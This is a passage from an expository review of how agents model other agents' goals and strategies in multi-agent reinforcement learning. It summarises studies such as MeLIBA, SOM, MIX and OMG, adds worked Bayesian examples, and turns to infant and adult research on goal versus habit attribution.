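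Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, wanted to separate an agent's lasting traits from its passing ones. Their method, MeLIBA, borrows this separation from an earlier network called ToMnet. It uses a vector m for the agent's "character", which stays the same, and a vector mₜ for its "mental state", which can change at every step. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in these vectors, so it represents a belief bₜ about the agent instead of a single estimate. Training increases

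E[log p(future actions | m, mₜ)] − KL(bₜ ‖ bₜ₋₁)

The first term is higher when m and mₜ, drawn from the belief, predict the agent's actions through to the end of the game. The second is the KL divergence between the new belief and the previous one, which discourages the belief from changing without good reason. The acting network receives the game state and the belief's means and variances. The variances let it learn to act differently when the belief is uncertain, for instance by making a move that reveals more about the other agent.

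Zintgraf and colleagues illustrated this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. They get 1 each if both swerve and −1 each if they crash. MeLIBA played 13 rounds against an opponent that would swerve once MeLIBA had swerved one, two or three times in a row, depending on the opponent's type. The best plan is to keep swerving until the opponent does too, which reveals its type, and then go straight whenever it is about to swerve. With only one number each, m soon separated the three types and mₜ tracked the number of swerves. A version without mₜ failed to learn the best plan.

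The separation didn't help in a second game, where MeLIBA collected coloured coins with a partner that either stuck to one colour or alternated between colours. It scored about 10 with or without mₜ, perhaps because a single vector could hold both the partner's type and the colour of its last coin. Training on prediction did help, since a network that received the same history without that training scored 7.7. A network that couldn't adapt to its partner scored 1.3. Unlike LIAM, MeLIBA needs the other agent's actions as input during play.

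More recent designs change how the network learns or what it predicts. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes two successors, CLAM and TransAM. Both also embed other agents' strategies using only the observer's local information. CLAM learns by comparing examples, and TransAM uses a transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

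Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, question whether the next action is always the right thing to predict. Predicting it is crucial in rock-paper-scissors, but a chess player also needs to anticipate positions many moves ahead. Their system trains four encoders, one each to predict the opponent's action, the opponent's observation, a future state of the game and the observer's own future rewards. Another network learns from reward how to weight the four encoders' embeddings. Predicting a future state is close to inferring a goal but not the same, because the game may be likely to reach a state that the opponent is trying to avoid.

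### What these models avoid and what they cost

None of these designs requires a planner, a list of goals or an assumption that the agent is rational. In *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, Nashed and Zilberstein (2022) object that plan and goal recognition methods assume optimal agents and need an accurate model of how the agent makes decisions, and that many also need noise-free observations. The commuter who keeps driving to her old office is not acting optimally, but an observer that counts her turns can still predict her next turn.

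As with trained goal recognisers, the training data can still introduce assumptions about rationality, for instance if all the practice partners were trained to earn rewards.

This freedom requires more data. A table of counts needs several visits to every situation, and the networks need many practice games in which the other agent's actions are available as training targets. A library also covers only the strategies in it, and an embedding is fitted only to the partners the network trained with, so the loss doesn't determine what the embedding will look like for a very different partner.

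These models also don't identify the purpose of the behaviour. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, point out that recurrent embeddings and methods like MeLIBA predict an opponent's strategy or type, but not where it is heading. In the coin game, MeLIBA's vectors can distinguish a partner that collects red coins from one that collects blue ones. The training objective gives the same score whether the red collector wants red coins or has a habit of walking to them. An agent trying to help by bringing this partner a coin would need to know which was true.

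## Which target helps an agent act well

An agent usually models others to choose its own actions better, but it may predict many of its partner's moves and still not know the one fact that its own choice depends on. Raileanu and colleagues designed three small games in which that fact is the other player's goal, and compared an agent that infers goals with agents that predict actions. Later studies used a wider range of games and found that the most useful thing to infer varies by game.

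### Two ways to fit the same actions

In all three games, two players share a grid. Each can see the whole grid but not the other's goal, and they can't send messages. Raileanu and colleagues call their method Self Other-Modeling (SOM). A SOM player has a neural network that takes in the state, the player's own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal, and gives a probability for each action. To interpret the other player, it runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped, and looks for the goal z that makes the latest action a most likely:

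choose z to minimise −log π_θ(a | s, z, own goal)

Here π_θ is the SOM player's own strategy, s is the state as seen from the other player's position, and θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed during a game. The SOM player starts with the same score for every goal on its list and, in most experiments, adjusts the scores ten times after each observed action. When it chooses its next move, it assumes that the other player has the goal with the highest score. After each game, training adjusts the weights to earn more reward.

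The main alternative is an adaptation of the opponent network by He and colleagues. It has a second network, with weights φ, that predicts what the other player will do next:

choose φ to minimise −log q_φ(a | s, own goal)

q_φ is the probability that this network gave to the action the other player took. The acting network then receives a vector from inside this network, in place of the inferred goal that a SOM player would use.

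Both methods fit the same actions with the same kind of penalty. SOM searches a short list of goals and uses the player's own strategy as the planner. The action predictor fits a strategy directly, and its vector can contain anything that helps predict the next move.

He et al. trained their basic network on reward alone because they wanted to maximise reward, not simulate the opponent accurately. Raileanu et al. trained their version to predict actions and left out the hand-designed features that summarised the opponent's behaviour. The games in Raileanu et al. therefore test action prediction, which is only one way of modelling a strategy.

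### Coins, recipes and doors

The coin game takes place on an eight-by-eight grid with 12 coins, four in each of three colours. Each player has a colour as its goal and gets ten moves. At the end, both players receive the same reward:

R = (coins of one player's colour)² + (coins of the other player's colour)² − (coins of the remaining colour)²

Each total includes the coins that either player picked up. If the pair collects 4 coins of one player's colour, 4 of the other's and none of the remaining colour, the reward is 16 + 16 − 0 = 32. If the totals are 4, 2 and 2, the pair has again collected eight coins, but the reward is 16 + 4 − 4 = 16, the same as for the first four coins alone. Picking up the other two colours in equal numbers adds nothing, so a player needs to know which of them its partner wants.

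SOM players earned more than every player that didn't infer goals. They collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the unwanted colour, though fewer than of their own. Players told their partner's colour collected it as often as their own. The action predictor and a player with no model of its partner each collected the partner's colour and the unwanted colour in equal numbers.

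In the recipe game, the players are rivals. Each needs three items, such as two suns and a star, and the grid holds only two items of each type. A player earns 1 for completing its recipe and loses 0.1 for each unneeded item it picks up. The recipes always overlap, so only one player can succeed. Suppose one player needs two suns and a star, and its rival needs two stars and a moon. The player can block the rival by taking a star first, but only if it knows that the rival also needs stars. SOM won about 75 to 80 per cent of its games against the players without goal inference, which won about 15 to 20 per cent. The action predictor only matched a player that had no model of its rival.

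In the door game, each player's goal lies behind one of five doors, and a door stays open only while somebody stands on its switch at the opposite side of the grid. Both players earn 3 when either reaches its goal, and lose 0.1 for every step. So one player has to give up its own goal, work out which door the other wants, and stand on that door's switch. The player that walks to the door doesn't need to infer anything. SOM again did best on average, but only slightly better than the action predictor.

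Raileanu and colleagues attribute this partly to timing. Across the three games, SOM found the right goal and kept to it until the end in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, it usually did so within the first five steps. In the door game, it took longer, which left the player less time to use what it had learned. The player also had to learn both roles before it could use its own strategy to interpret a partner in either role.

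### Why predicting half the moves didn't help

In the coin game, the action predictor got about half of its partner's actions right but still couldn't pick the right coins. Random guesses among the five available actions would be right a fifth of the time.

Suppose the player's colour is orange, and its partner wants either cyan or red. If the nearest cyan coin and the nearest red coin both lie to the partner's east, the partner will go east whichever colour it wants. A network can predict this step without information about the colour. It can also predict steps better than chance by learning that players rarely walk into the edge of the grid or turn straight back.

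The player must choose between a cyan coin and a red one. Before anybody has collected a coin, a coin of the partner's colour adds 1 to the reward and a coin of the unwanted colour subtracts 1. If cyan and red are equally likely to be the partner's colour, taking either coin is worth 0 on average. Knowing that the partner's next step will be east doesn't change those odds.

A much better action predictor would probably have to distinguish the colours, because a partner that wants cyan eventually moves differently from one that wants red. Even then, the acting network would have to learn from reward alone which part of the vector represents the colour. In SOM, the estimate is one of the three colours, in the same form as the player's own goal.

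SOM's success also depends on having a complete list of possible goals (three colours, four recipes or five doors). Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues object that many environments provide no such list. SOM also assumes that the other player would act as it would. This was reasonable here, because the players learned the same games in the same way, but a partner that wanted cyan and took odd routes could mislead it. Raileanu and colleagues say that in future work they want to model partners that differ from the observer.

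The games were also chosen so that each player's reward depends on both players' goals. The results show that inferring a goal can help in such games and that predicting actions can be a poor substitute, but they don't show that goal inference is better in general.

### Intentional models and the tiger

*Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) reports a comparison on the two-agent tiger problem in which the observer had no short list of goals. The observer knew which actions the other agent could take and what that agent could hear, but had to estimate eight numbers: the agent's starting belief, two probabilities for how the tiger moves, two for how reliable the sounds are, and three rewards.

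The observer started with 2,000 candidate models spread evenly over the possible values, with rewards between −200 and 200. After each observation, it gave more weight to the candidates that explained the observation well and drew new candidates close to them. In the hardest test, the observed agent opened a door only after three growls in a row from the same side. After 50 steps, the average estimates were −0.95 for listening (true value −1), −99.23 for meeting the tiger (true value −100) and 10.09 for finding the prize (true value 10).

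The agent's behaviour can't account for all of this precision. It could have shown the rewards' relative sizes, but multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the best actions unchanged, so something else must have set their scale.

Han and Gmytrasiewicz then measured how often the observer mispredicted the other agent's actions. The intentional model made the fewest mistakes, followed by fictitious play and then the no-information model. But fictitious play is a weak example of strategy inference because it ignores what the agent has just heard or done. One of the observed agents had good hearing and little to fear from the tiger, so it listened and opened a door on alternate turns. An observer that always predicted this agent's most common action would be wrong about half the time. A strategy model that used only the agent's last action would predict every switch between listening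 and opening, although it might not predict which door the agent would choose.

The finite state controllers of Panella and Gmytrasiewicz can represent such behaviour without beliefs or rewards, but the experiment didn't include them. The experiment also measured prediction errors, not the observer's reward, so it doesn't show that the observer acted better.

In a later version presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Han and Gmytrasiewicz reported that intentional models again did better than subintentional ones. In the NeurIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer called the results "rather inconclusive" because the paper lacked standard methods for comparison and tests of statistical significance, but raised the score after reading the reply. Another pointed out that the method needed up to 2,000 samples even for very small problems, and asked why anyone with a larger problem wouldn't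 use a subintentional model.

### Four predictions, and none that always works

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested several kinds of prediction in the same games. Their system, MIX, combines the four encoders described earlier, which predict the opponent's action, the opponent's observation, a future state of the game and the agent's own future reward. They also trained agents that each used only one of these encoders. All the agents learned to act with the same reinforcement learning method.

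| Game | What happens | Single predictions that worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Two players bet on who has the higher of three cards | The opponent's observation, a future state |
| Predator-prey | A prey with limited sight earns 1 for touching exactly one predator and loses 1 for touching several | The agent's own future reward |
| Level-based foraging | Two agents collect food, some of which needs both of them | The agent's own future reward |
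| Football | An attacker tries to score past six defenders | The opponents' actions |

Each individual predictor did poorly in at least one game. Predicting the opponents' actions was competitive in football but generally weak elsewhere. Predicting future reward worked better than any other individual predictor in predator-prey and foraging but did poorly in poker. MIX matched the best individual predictor in predator-prey, beat all of the individual predictors in foraging and football, and did slightly worse than the observation predictor in poker.

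The poker result makes sense because the opponent's observation includes its card, and an agent that can guess the card knows much better whether to bet. The problem with future reward may be that it depends on what the agent itself does next. A player who expects to lose the hand still has to work out whether folding would lose less than calling.

The same pattern appeared when they compared MIX with complete systems from earlier work. LIAM, which predicts actions and observations, did about as well as MIX in poker but worse in the more complicated games. OMG, which represents the opponent's intention as a future state, matched MIX in foraging when the opponents were fairly similar. But in one version of predator-prey, OMG did worse than an agent with no opponent model, so a poor choice of target can be worse than not modeling the opponent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute OMG's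 result to the prey's limited sight, which makes future states hard to predict.

The differences between the methods generally grew when the opponents' strategies were more varied. If all the opponents play alike, one good response works against all of them, so the agent gains little by telling them apart. MIX kept its advantage even when the researchers let the prey see every predator, because the predators' positions don't reveal how they will play.

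Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also trained a single encoder on all four tasks. It scored lower than MIX, although it had about as many weights as MIX's four encoders combined. They suspect that the tasks required conflicting changes to the shared weights.

This study shows that a designer can't choose one kind of prediction in advance and expect it to work in every game. It doesn't settle whether goals or strategies are the better target, because none of the four predictors uses a planner to infer what the opponent wants, SOM wasn't tested, and the opponents had fixed strategies.

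### When a rival's destination matters

Petran and Edelkamp studied a game in which the rival's final goal is obvious but its current subgoal isn't. Two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. An agent earns one point for each piece it reaches first and half a point if both arrive together. Fog hides everything more than two or five cells away, depending on the experiment, and neither agent can see through walls. Both want as much food as possible, so the useful thing to infer is which piece the rival is heading for.

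Their model predicts the rival's destination as a heatmap that gives each cell a probability. After each game, a program labels every recorded step with the next piece of food the rival reached. A neural network learns to predict these labels from what the agent saw at the time. The network that chooses the agent's actions receives the heatmap as an extra layer added to its map of walls and food.

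Petran and Edelkamp compared this agent with an otherwise similar learner that had no heatmap. They trained both against a "greedy" forager, which goes for the nearest food it believes it can reach first. They then tested both against the greedy forager, a simpler one that picks a piece of food at random, and a tracker that sees through the fog and races to the food nearest the learner.

To find out whether the agent used the heatmap while playing, they also ran a blindfold test, in which they replaced the heatmap with zeros after training. These are the results on a map with scattered food, where an even share is 3.5 pieces:

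| Rival | Sight in cells | Extra food with the heatmap | Extra food with the heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The figures show how much more food the agent collected than the learner without a heatmap. The heatmap helped against both foragers, and blanking it removed the advantage in every case but one. Against the greedy forager, blanking the heatmap reduced the agent's own total by 1.10 pieces in thick fog but only 0.48 in thin fog, so the agent relied on the prediction more when it could see less.

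Against the tracker, the advantage almost disappeared. The tracker's destination depends mostly on where the learner is, which the learner already knows, while a forager's depends on plans the learner can't see. Blanking the heatmap in thick fog still left the agent with about 0.4 fewer pieces, perhaps because the heatmap had helped it anticipate the tracker's approach.

The advantage was also small on a second map, where the food lies close together, as long as the learner without a heatmap had trained successfully. An agent that loses a race there can take the next piece, so knowing the rival's destination helps little. On the first map, information that is easier to obtain could replace the heatmap in some conditions. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a map of where the food and the rival probably were, the advantage over the greedy forager fell from 0.96 to 0.04 pieces in thin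 fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog.

The agents in the table learned from the next three rewards at a time. Petran and Edelkamp also trained agents that learned from only one, and the comparison with the map of probable positions averages over both kinds. Learning from one reward at a time makes training less stable, and the learner without a heatmap often ended up playing badly. The heatmap agent never failed in this way, and it kept much of its advantage when the heatmap was taken away after training. On the map with closely spaced food, in thick fog, it beat the learner without a heatmap by 0.57 pieces when it could use its heatmap and by 0.53 when it couldn't. In these cases, the opponent model mainly helped the agent learn a good strategy, and the agent hardly needed the predictions afterwards.

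Petran and Edelkamp point out several weaknesses in the evidence. They trained only three agents in each condition. Blanking the heatmap removes information, but it also gives the network an input it didn't see in training, which may account for some of the drop. The heatmap also summarises past observations that the other learner never receives, and a simple memory might have given that learner some of the same benefit. The experiment compares destination inference only with having no opponent model, so it can't show whether a good strategy model would have done as well.

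### What the best response depends on

The results make more sense when one writes out how an agent chooses its action. After a history h, the value of an action a is

value of a = Σₓ P(x | h) × Q(a, x)

Here x is whatever the agent doesn't know about the other agent, and Q(a, x) is the reward the agent can expect from action a given x. The best response is the action with the highest Q. If two values of x give the same Q for every action, the agent has no reason to tell them apart. In the coin game, x has to include the partner's colour because the colour appears in the reward formula. In the foraging game, x is the rival's destination because food is worth less to an agent that arrives second.

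In a zero-sum game like rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, knowing the opponent's goal is not enough to gain an advantage. A player knows before the first round that its opponent wants to win, and this leads it to the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move a third of the time. Nobody can exploit that strategy, but it earns 0 on average against every opponent. To earn more than 0 on average, a player has to know something about its opponent's strategy. The player in the earlier example could expect 0.5 per round from scissors because it had estimated how often its opponent played paper.

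*The Learning Approach to Games* (2025) gives an even simpler example, in which two players keep moving between two states. The catcher tries to end up in the same state as the evader, and the evader tries to prevent this. Suppose the catcher gains 1 for a catch and loses 1 for a miss. Again, no equilibrium strategy earns more than 0 on average. But if the evader spends 60 per cent of its time in one state, a catcher that always goes there earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. The catcher has to keep watching, though, because the evader may be showing a preference only to lure the catcher into following it.

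He and colleagues studied a more realistic game of this kind. In quiz bowl, players hear a question that begins with obscure clues and gets easier, and the first to buzz may answer. In their version, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. Everybody wants to answer correctly before the others do, so the important unknown is how long the opponent will wait. Using records of human players, He and colleagues compared a program that ignored its opponent, one that treated the opponent as part of the world, and one that modelled it:

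| Share of the question the opponent usually hears before buzzing | Ignores the opponent | Opponent as part of the world | Models the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | −0.46 | −0.72 | −0.46 |
| 25–50% | 1.48 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| 50–75% | −2.76 | −2.33 | −1.44 |
| 75–100% | −1.97 | −1.01 | 0.56 |

Modelling the opponent helped most against patient opponents. The program without an opponent model buzzed as soon as it was confident, and against the most patient group it buzzed too early with a wrong answer 38 per cent of the time. The program with an opponent model did so 22 per cent of the time, because it had learned that it could wait for more clues.

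This program has a structure much like the formula for the value of an action. It contains several "expert" networks, each of which estimates how good every action is against one kind of opponent:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a)

The weights wᵢ depend on the opponent's past behaviour. The program learns both the experts and the weights from reward, so it divides opponents into kinds that call for different responses. He and colleagues also trained it to predict when the opponent would buzz, and its average reward fell from 1.29 to 1.00. The same extra training raised the reward of a simpler version without separate experts from 1.04 to 1.34. Action prediction can therefore help a network that has no better way to organise its observations, but it can also interfere with distinctions that a network has learned from reward.

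An agent often needs to know much less than its opponent's full strategy. In the poker game that Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues used, two numbers describe any sensible strategy for the second player: how often it bets with the lowest card after the first player has passed, and how often it calls a bet with the middle card. Both can take any value from 0 to 1. These strategies fall into six regions, and all the strategies in a region have the same best reply. Once the first player has identified the region, it doesn't need to estimate the two numbers more precisely.

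For the same reason, a player with a more accurate model doesn't always earn more. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) shows that, for its planning method, the loss from mispredicting another agent's intentions is at most proportional to the size of the error, but the actual loss can be much smaller. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 25 per cent of the time and paper the rest. Scissors is the best response as long as the player's estimate for rock is below one third. A player that estimates 5 per cent is off by 20 percentage points but chooses scissors and loses nothing. A player that estimates 35 per cent is off by only 10 points, but it chooses paper and earns 0.25 per round on average instead of 0.5.

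Knowing the opponent's goal can still help in a zero-sum game before the agent has seen many moves. The agent can start by predicting that a strong opponent will play close to the equilibrium, as Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker program does. In such a game, the goal is useful only because it helps the agent predict the opponent's actions.

In the coin game, knowing a partner's goal can help a player even when it can already predict the partner's actions. If the partner stood still for the whole game, the player could predict its actions perfectly but would still earn more if it knew the partner's colour. However, the player couldn't infer the colour from a partner that never moved.

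## Which model still predicts when the situation changes

An observer often builds a model in one setting and then needs it in another. For example, a delivery robot might learn how nurses move around a hospital before builders close a corridor. It has no observations from the new layout, so it has to rely on the parts of its model that still apply. A common argument for goal inference is that the agent's goal probably stays the same after such a change, while its strategy may not.

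### Why a goal might carry over

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent keeps its goal when its surroundings change.
2. The agent works out a new way to reach that goal.
3. The observer knows the new surroundings and can work out the same new way by running its planner again.

If all three are true, the observer can predict behaviour it has never seen. An observer with only a strategy model cannot work out how the agent will adapt, so even a small change can make its predictions wrong. For example, an agent that walks close to a ledge on a dry floor should keep further away once the floor is wet and it sometimes slips. The penalty for falling is the same on both floors, but the agent's old strategy now predicts its path poorly.

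Ng and Russell gave an early version of this argument in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the reward function, as opposed to the strategy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, applies this to self-driving cars. A car that has learned the right reward function from human drivers can find its own strategy, so it doesn't need the exact details of how they drove.

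The car in this example uses the inferred goal to drive well itself. This is easier to justify than using the goal to predict a driver, because the car can do all the replanning. To predict what a human driver will do on a new road, the car also has to assume that the human will replan.

In economics, Robert Lucas (1976) made a similar argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Economists were using statistical models of past behaviour to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that people take policy into account when they decide how to behave, so a new policy changes the patterns the models describe. The usual example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data that linked higher inflation with lower unemployment. If a government allows more inflation in order to create jobs, the pattern breaks down once people expect the extra inflation and set wages and prices accordingly.

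In this report's terms, those models described strategies. Lucas accepted that the problem matters only occasionally for short-term forecasts, but he thought it made the models invalid for comparing policies. Similarly, an observer that only wants to predict the next few moves in familiar surroundings can do well with a strategy model.

Any of the three premises can fail. A shopper who wants soup on a cold day may want ice cream on a hot one. The commuter who drives to her old office still wants to get to work, but she doesn't replan. An observer that doesn't know the corridor is closed will predict that the nurses walk down it. The observer also needs the right reward function, and many can fit the same behaviour. The walker penalised for detours moved exactly like the walker that wants the red coin, but the two will take different paths if the coin is moved and the penalties stay in place.

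### Swapping the coins

Suppose the walker returns to its starting corner and somebody swaps the coins, so the red coin is now north and the blue coin is east. The observer has seen one walk, which began with two steps east.

The goal model's belief in red was 0.989 after that walk. From the corner, a walker that wants red now goes north with probability 0.881, and one that wants blue does so with probability 0.119. The model therefore predicts

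P(north) = 0.989 × 0.881 + 0.011 × 0.119 = 0.87

Swapping the coins doesn't change the move counts, so the frequency model still gives east a probability of 2/3 from this corner.

The goal model predicts better if the walker wants the red coin, and the frequency model predicts better if the walker always goes east. The first walk fits both possibilities, so the observer can't tell which model to trust.

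The goal model also adjusts slowly to a walker acting out of habit, because habit is not one of its hypotheses. If the walker goes east after the swap, the probability the model assigns to red falls only to 0.93. After a second step east, it gives red and blue even odds again, although the walker has gone east every time.

The observer can avoid this by adding a third hypothesis, that the agent has a habit of going east and makes another move 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the priors are 0.45 for each coin and 0.1 for the habit.

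| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the first two steps | Belief before the swap | Probability of east after the swap | Belief after that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants red | 0.45 | 0.881 × 0.787 = 0.693 | 0.769 | 0.119 | 0.30 |
| Wants blue | 0.45 | 0.119 × 0.063 = 0.0075 | 0.008 | 0.881 | 0.02 |
| Always goes east | 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 0.223 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The sums for the habit are:

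After the first walk: (0.1 × 0.9025) / (0.45 × 0.693 + 0.45 × 0.0075 + 0.1 × 0.9025) = 0.090 / 0.406 = 0.22

After one step east following the swap: (0.223 × 0.95) / (0.769 × 0.119 + 0.008 × 0.881 + 0.223 × 0.95) = 0.212 / 0.310 = 0.68

Before that step, this observer expects north with probability 0.69, which is lower than the pure goal model's probability. The observer's belief in the habit drops to about 0.02 if the walker goes north and rises to 0.95 if the walker goes east twice.

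The prior makes a large difference. With a prior of 0.3 for the habit and 0.35 for each coin, the observer's belief in the habit would already be 0.52 after the first walk, and it would assign a probability of 0.56 to east after the swap.

Watching more walks before the swap would have given the observer little evidence about whether the walker cares where the coin is. Each further walk that begins with two steps east multiplies the odds of the habit against red by 0.9025 / 0.693, or about 1.3, so after eight such walks the belief in the habit would be 0.65. But this happens only because a walker with β = 1 makes more mistakes than the habit allows. With β at 2, a walker that wants red would take those two steps with probability 0.95, and each repetition would favour red instead. The repeated walks therefore give evidence about how often the walker slips. By contrast, a single step east after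 the swap multiplies the odds of the habit by about 8.

The frequency model's prediction also depends on how the observer records the moves. It predicted east because the table lists only the walker's cell. If the table also listed the positions of the coins, the new layout would have no counts, and the model would give east and north equal odds. The observer could instead record whether each move went towards the red coin or away from it. Both moves went towards it, so the same counting rule gives a probability of (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 3/4 that the next move will too, and that direction is now north. A strategy model can therefore still predict well after the swap if the observer describes the moves in terms that still apply, but two steps east aren't enough to show which terms those are.

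### Infants and the same swap

Developmental psychologists have tried the same swap on babies. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes an experiment, published by Woodward in 1998, in which infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys that sat side by side. The hand grasped the same toy repeatedly until the infants' looking times fell to a set level. The experimenter then switched the toys. In some later trials, the hand reached for the same toy in its new place, and in others it reached to the old place and grasped the other toy.

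Infants usually look longer at something they didn't expect. An infant who has learned only the path should look longer when the hand goes somewhere new, while one who has learned the goal should look longer when the hand takes a different toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took a different toy, and so did five-month-olds, though the effect was weaker. When an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead, nine-month-olds didn't show this pattern.

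Woo, Liu and Spelke (2021) report in *Open-Minded, Not Naïve* that many laboratories have replicated this result. Three-month-olds, however, look about equally long at both kinds of reach. Woo and colleagues considered two explanations. Babies this young may not realise that people reach for things in order to do something with them. Or, because the hand has always gone to the same toy in the same place, they may be unsure whether the person wants that toy or whatever is in that place.

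To test the first explanation, Woo and colleagues made the toys change colour and a bell sound when the hand touched one. Twenty infants still looked about equally long at both reaches, averaging 21.5 seconds when the hand took a different toy and 21.3 seconds when it went to a different place. In a second experiment, with 24 infants, the toys also switched places several times before the test, and the hand followed the same toy each time. In the test, these infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy. Like the observer of the walker, they needed to see the toys switch places to distinguish the goal from the path.

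Three-month-olds can't yet pick up objects without help, so they can't be inferring the goal from their own experience of reaching, the way Raileanu and colleagues' agent uses its own strategy to infer another agent's goal.

Looking time measures how infants react after a reach. To measure prediction, researchers track where infants look before the hand arrives, and the results conflict. Cannon and Woodward reported in 2012 that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the same toy in its new place. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, used an animated fish that swam behind a screen towards one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, 9- and 12-month-olds expected the fish to follow its old path. Only three-year-olds and adults looked ahead to the object it had swum to before, while two-year-olds showed a mixture of both expectations.

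Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to find out why the two studies disagreed. In five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, they changed the fish film step by step until it closely resembled Cannon and Woodward's film of a hand. A second laboratory tested another 104 people (11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults). The infants did not look ahead to the goal in any of the experiments. They looked along the old path, whether they were watching a hand or an animated figure.

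Infants may notice that a hand has taken a different toy without having predicted where it would go. They may also remember both the toy and the path but use the path for quick predictions. In an earlier study that Ganglmayer and colleagues describe, 15-month-olds took longer to look ahead when they looked towards the goal than when they followed the old path, which gives this second idea some support. The eye-tracking results are more direct evidence of which model infants use to predict, and the largest set of them favours the path.

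### When people expect a habit

Adults know that other people have habits. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) ran a series of experiments to test whether adults take this into account when they predict what someone will do. They started from research on how habits form, including an older study in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Experimenters then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training carried on. Both groups had the same reason to stop, so an observer who relied on what the rats wanted would have been wrong about the heavily trained ones.

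In Gershman and colleagues' first experiment, 264 people looked at a map and watched someone take the shortest route home from work, either twice or eight times. A shortcut then opened. Among people who had seen the route twice, 94 per cent predicted that the person would use the shortcut, compared with 86 per cent of those who had seen it eight times. More repetition made people more likely to expect the person to act out of habit, but most still expected the person to plan.

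Observers may have been too confident that the person would take the new shortcut. Gershman and colleagues report that in studies of virtual mazes, most participants overlooked half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions. The researchers suspect that people attribute habits to others too rarely, but they couldn't confirm this because they had no measure of how often someone would really miss this shortcut.

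People took more account of habits when the question mentioned them. In one version, 51 people read that a man called Bob might have formed a habit, then estimated how likely he was to miss the shortcut after commuting for between 5 and 100 days. Their estimates rose with the number of days, from about 0.3 to about 0.5. When 33 other people answered the same question without the word "habit", the number of days made no significant difference.

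Habits mattered much more in another story, about a man starting a new job. His employer warns him that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. People predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average answer was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise, so in the second case people thought he was slightly more likely to jam the door than not. When his doorknobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average was 33 if he was in a hurry and turned the knob at once, but 64 if he had plenty of time and hesitated first. People also expected more mistakes if he was preoccupied with a meeting.

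An observer of the walker could use similar clues, giving the habit a higher prior if the walker had made the same trip many times or set off without pausing.

Gershman and colleagues also told some people that the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague inside, and asked them why. When his doorknobs at home turned the same way, 32 of 41 people chose habit as the explanation and only 1 thought he had wanted to trap the colleague. When his doorknobs turned the other way, 27 thought it was an accident and 5 thought he had done it on purpose. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an observer whose model leaves out habits may invent a goal to explain a strange action when it has no other explanation.

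### Subgoals that different strategies share

So far the agent has stayed the same while its surroundings changed. An observer may also meet a new agent in familiar surroundings, as when a robot gets a new co-worker. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning usually test this kind of transfer.

In *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024) argue that inferring subgoals helps with new agents because agents with different strategies often share subgoals. A new partner may reach familiar subgoals in an unfamiliar way or combine them differently.

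Their system is OMG, which Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues later compared with MIX. OMG learns what to predict by looking back over finished games. At each moment, it considers the states that the game reached in the next few steps and picks one as the subgoal:

- the optimistic version picks the state that is best for the observer
- the conservative version picks the state that is worst for the observer

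A neural network then learns to infer an embedding of that state from the history, and the acting network receives the embedding along with the current state. The system looks up to five steps ahead in two simple games and up to ten in the combat game StarCraft II. Looking only one step ahead would amount to predicting actions, while looking too far can skip important states.

OMG's subgoal, like other predictions of a future state, isn't quite a goal, especially since OMG selects it according to the observer's objective. OMG has no planner for the other agent, so it can't predict the agent's new route when the surroundings change. Its predictions rely on new partners passing through states like those already in its data.

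Yu and colleagues' main test of transfer used team battles in StarCraft II. The agent practised with partners drawn from ten strategies, then joined partners drawn from 30 others produced by three learning methods. The optimistic version won more often than LIAM and an action predictor based on He and colleagues' work. On the map with eight-member teams, it won 90.2 per cent of battles alongside seven partners with the same training, and 70.5 per cent when the seven came from different training runs.

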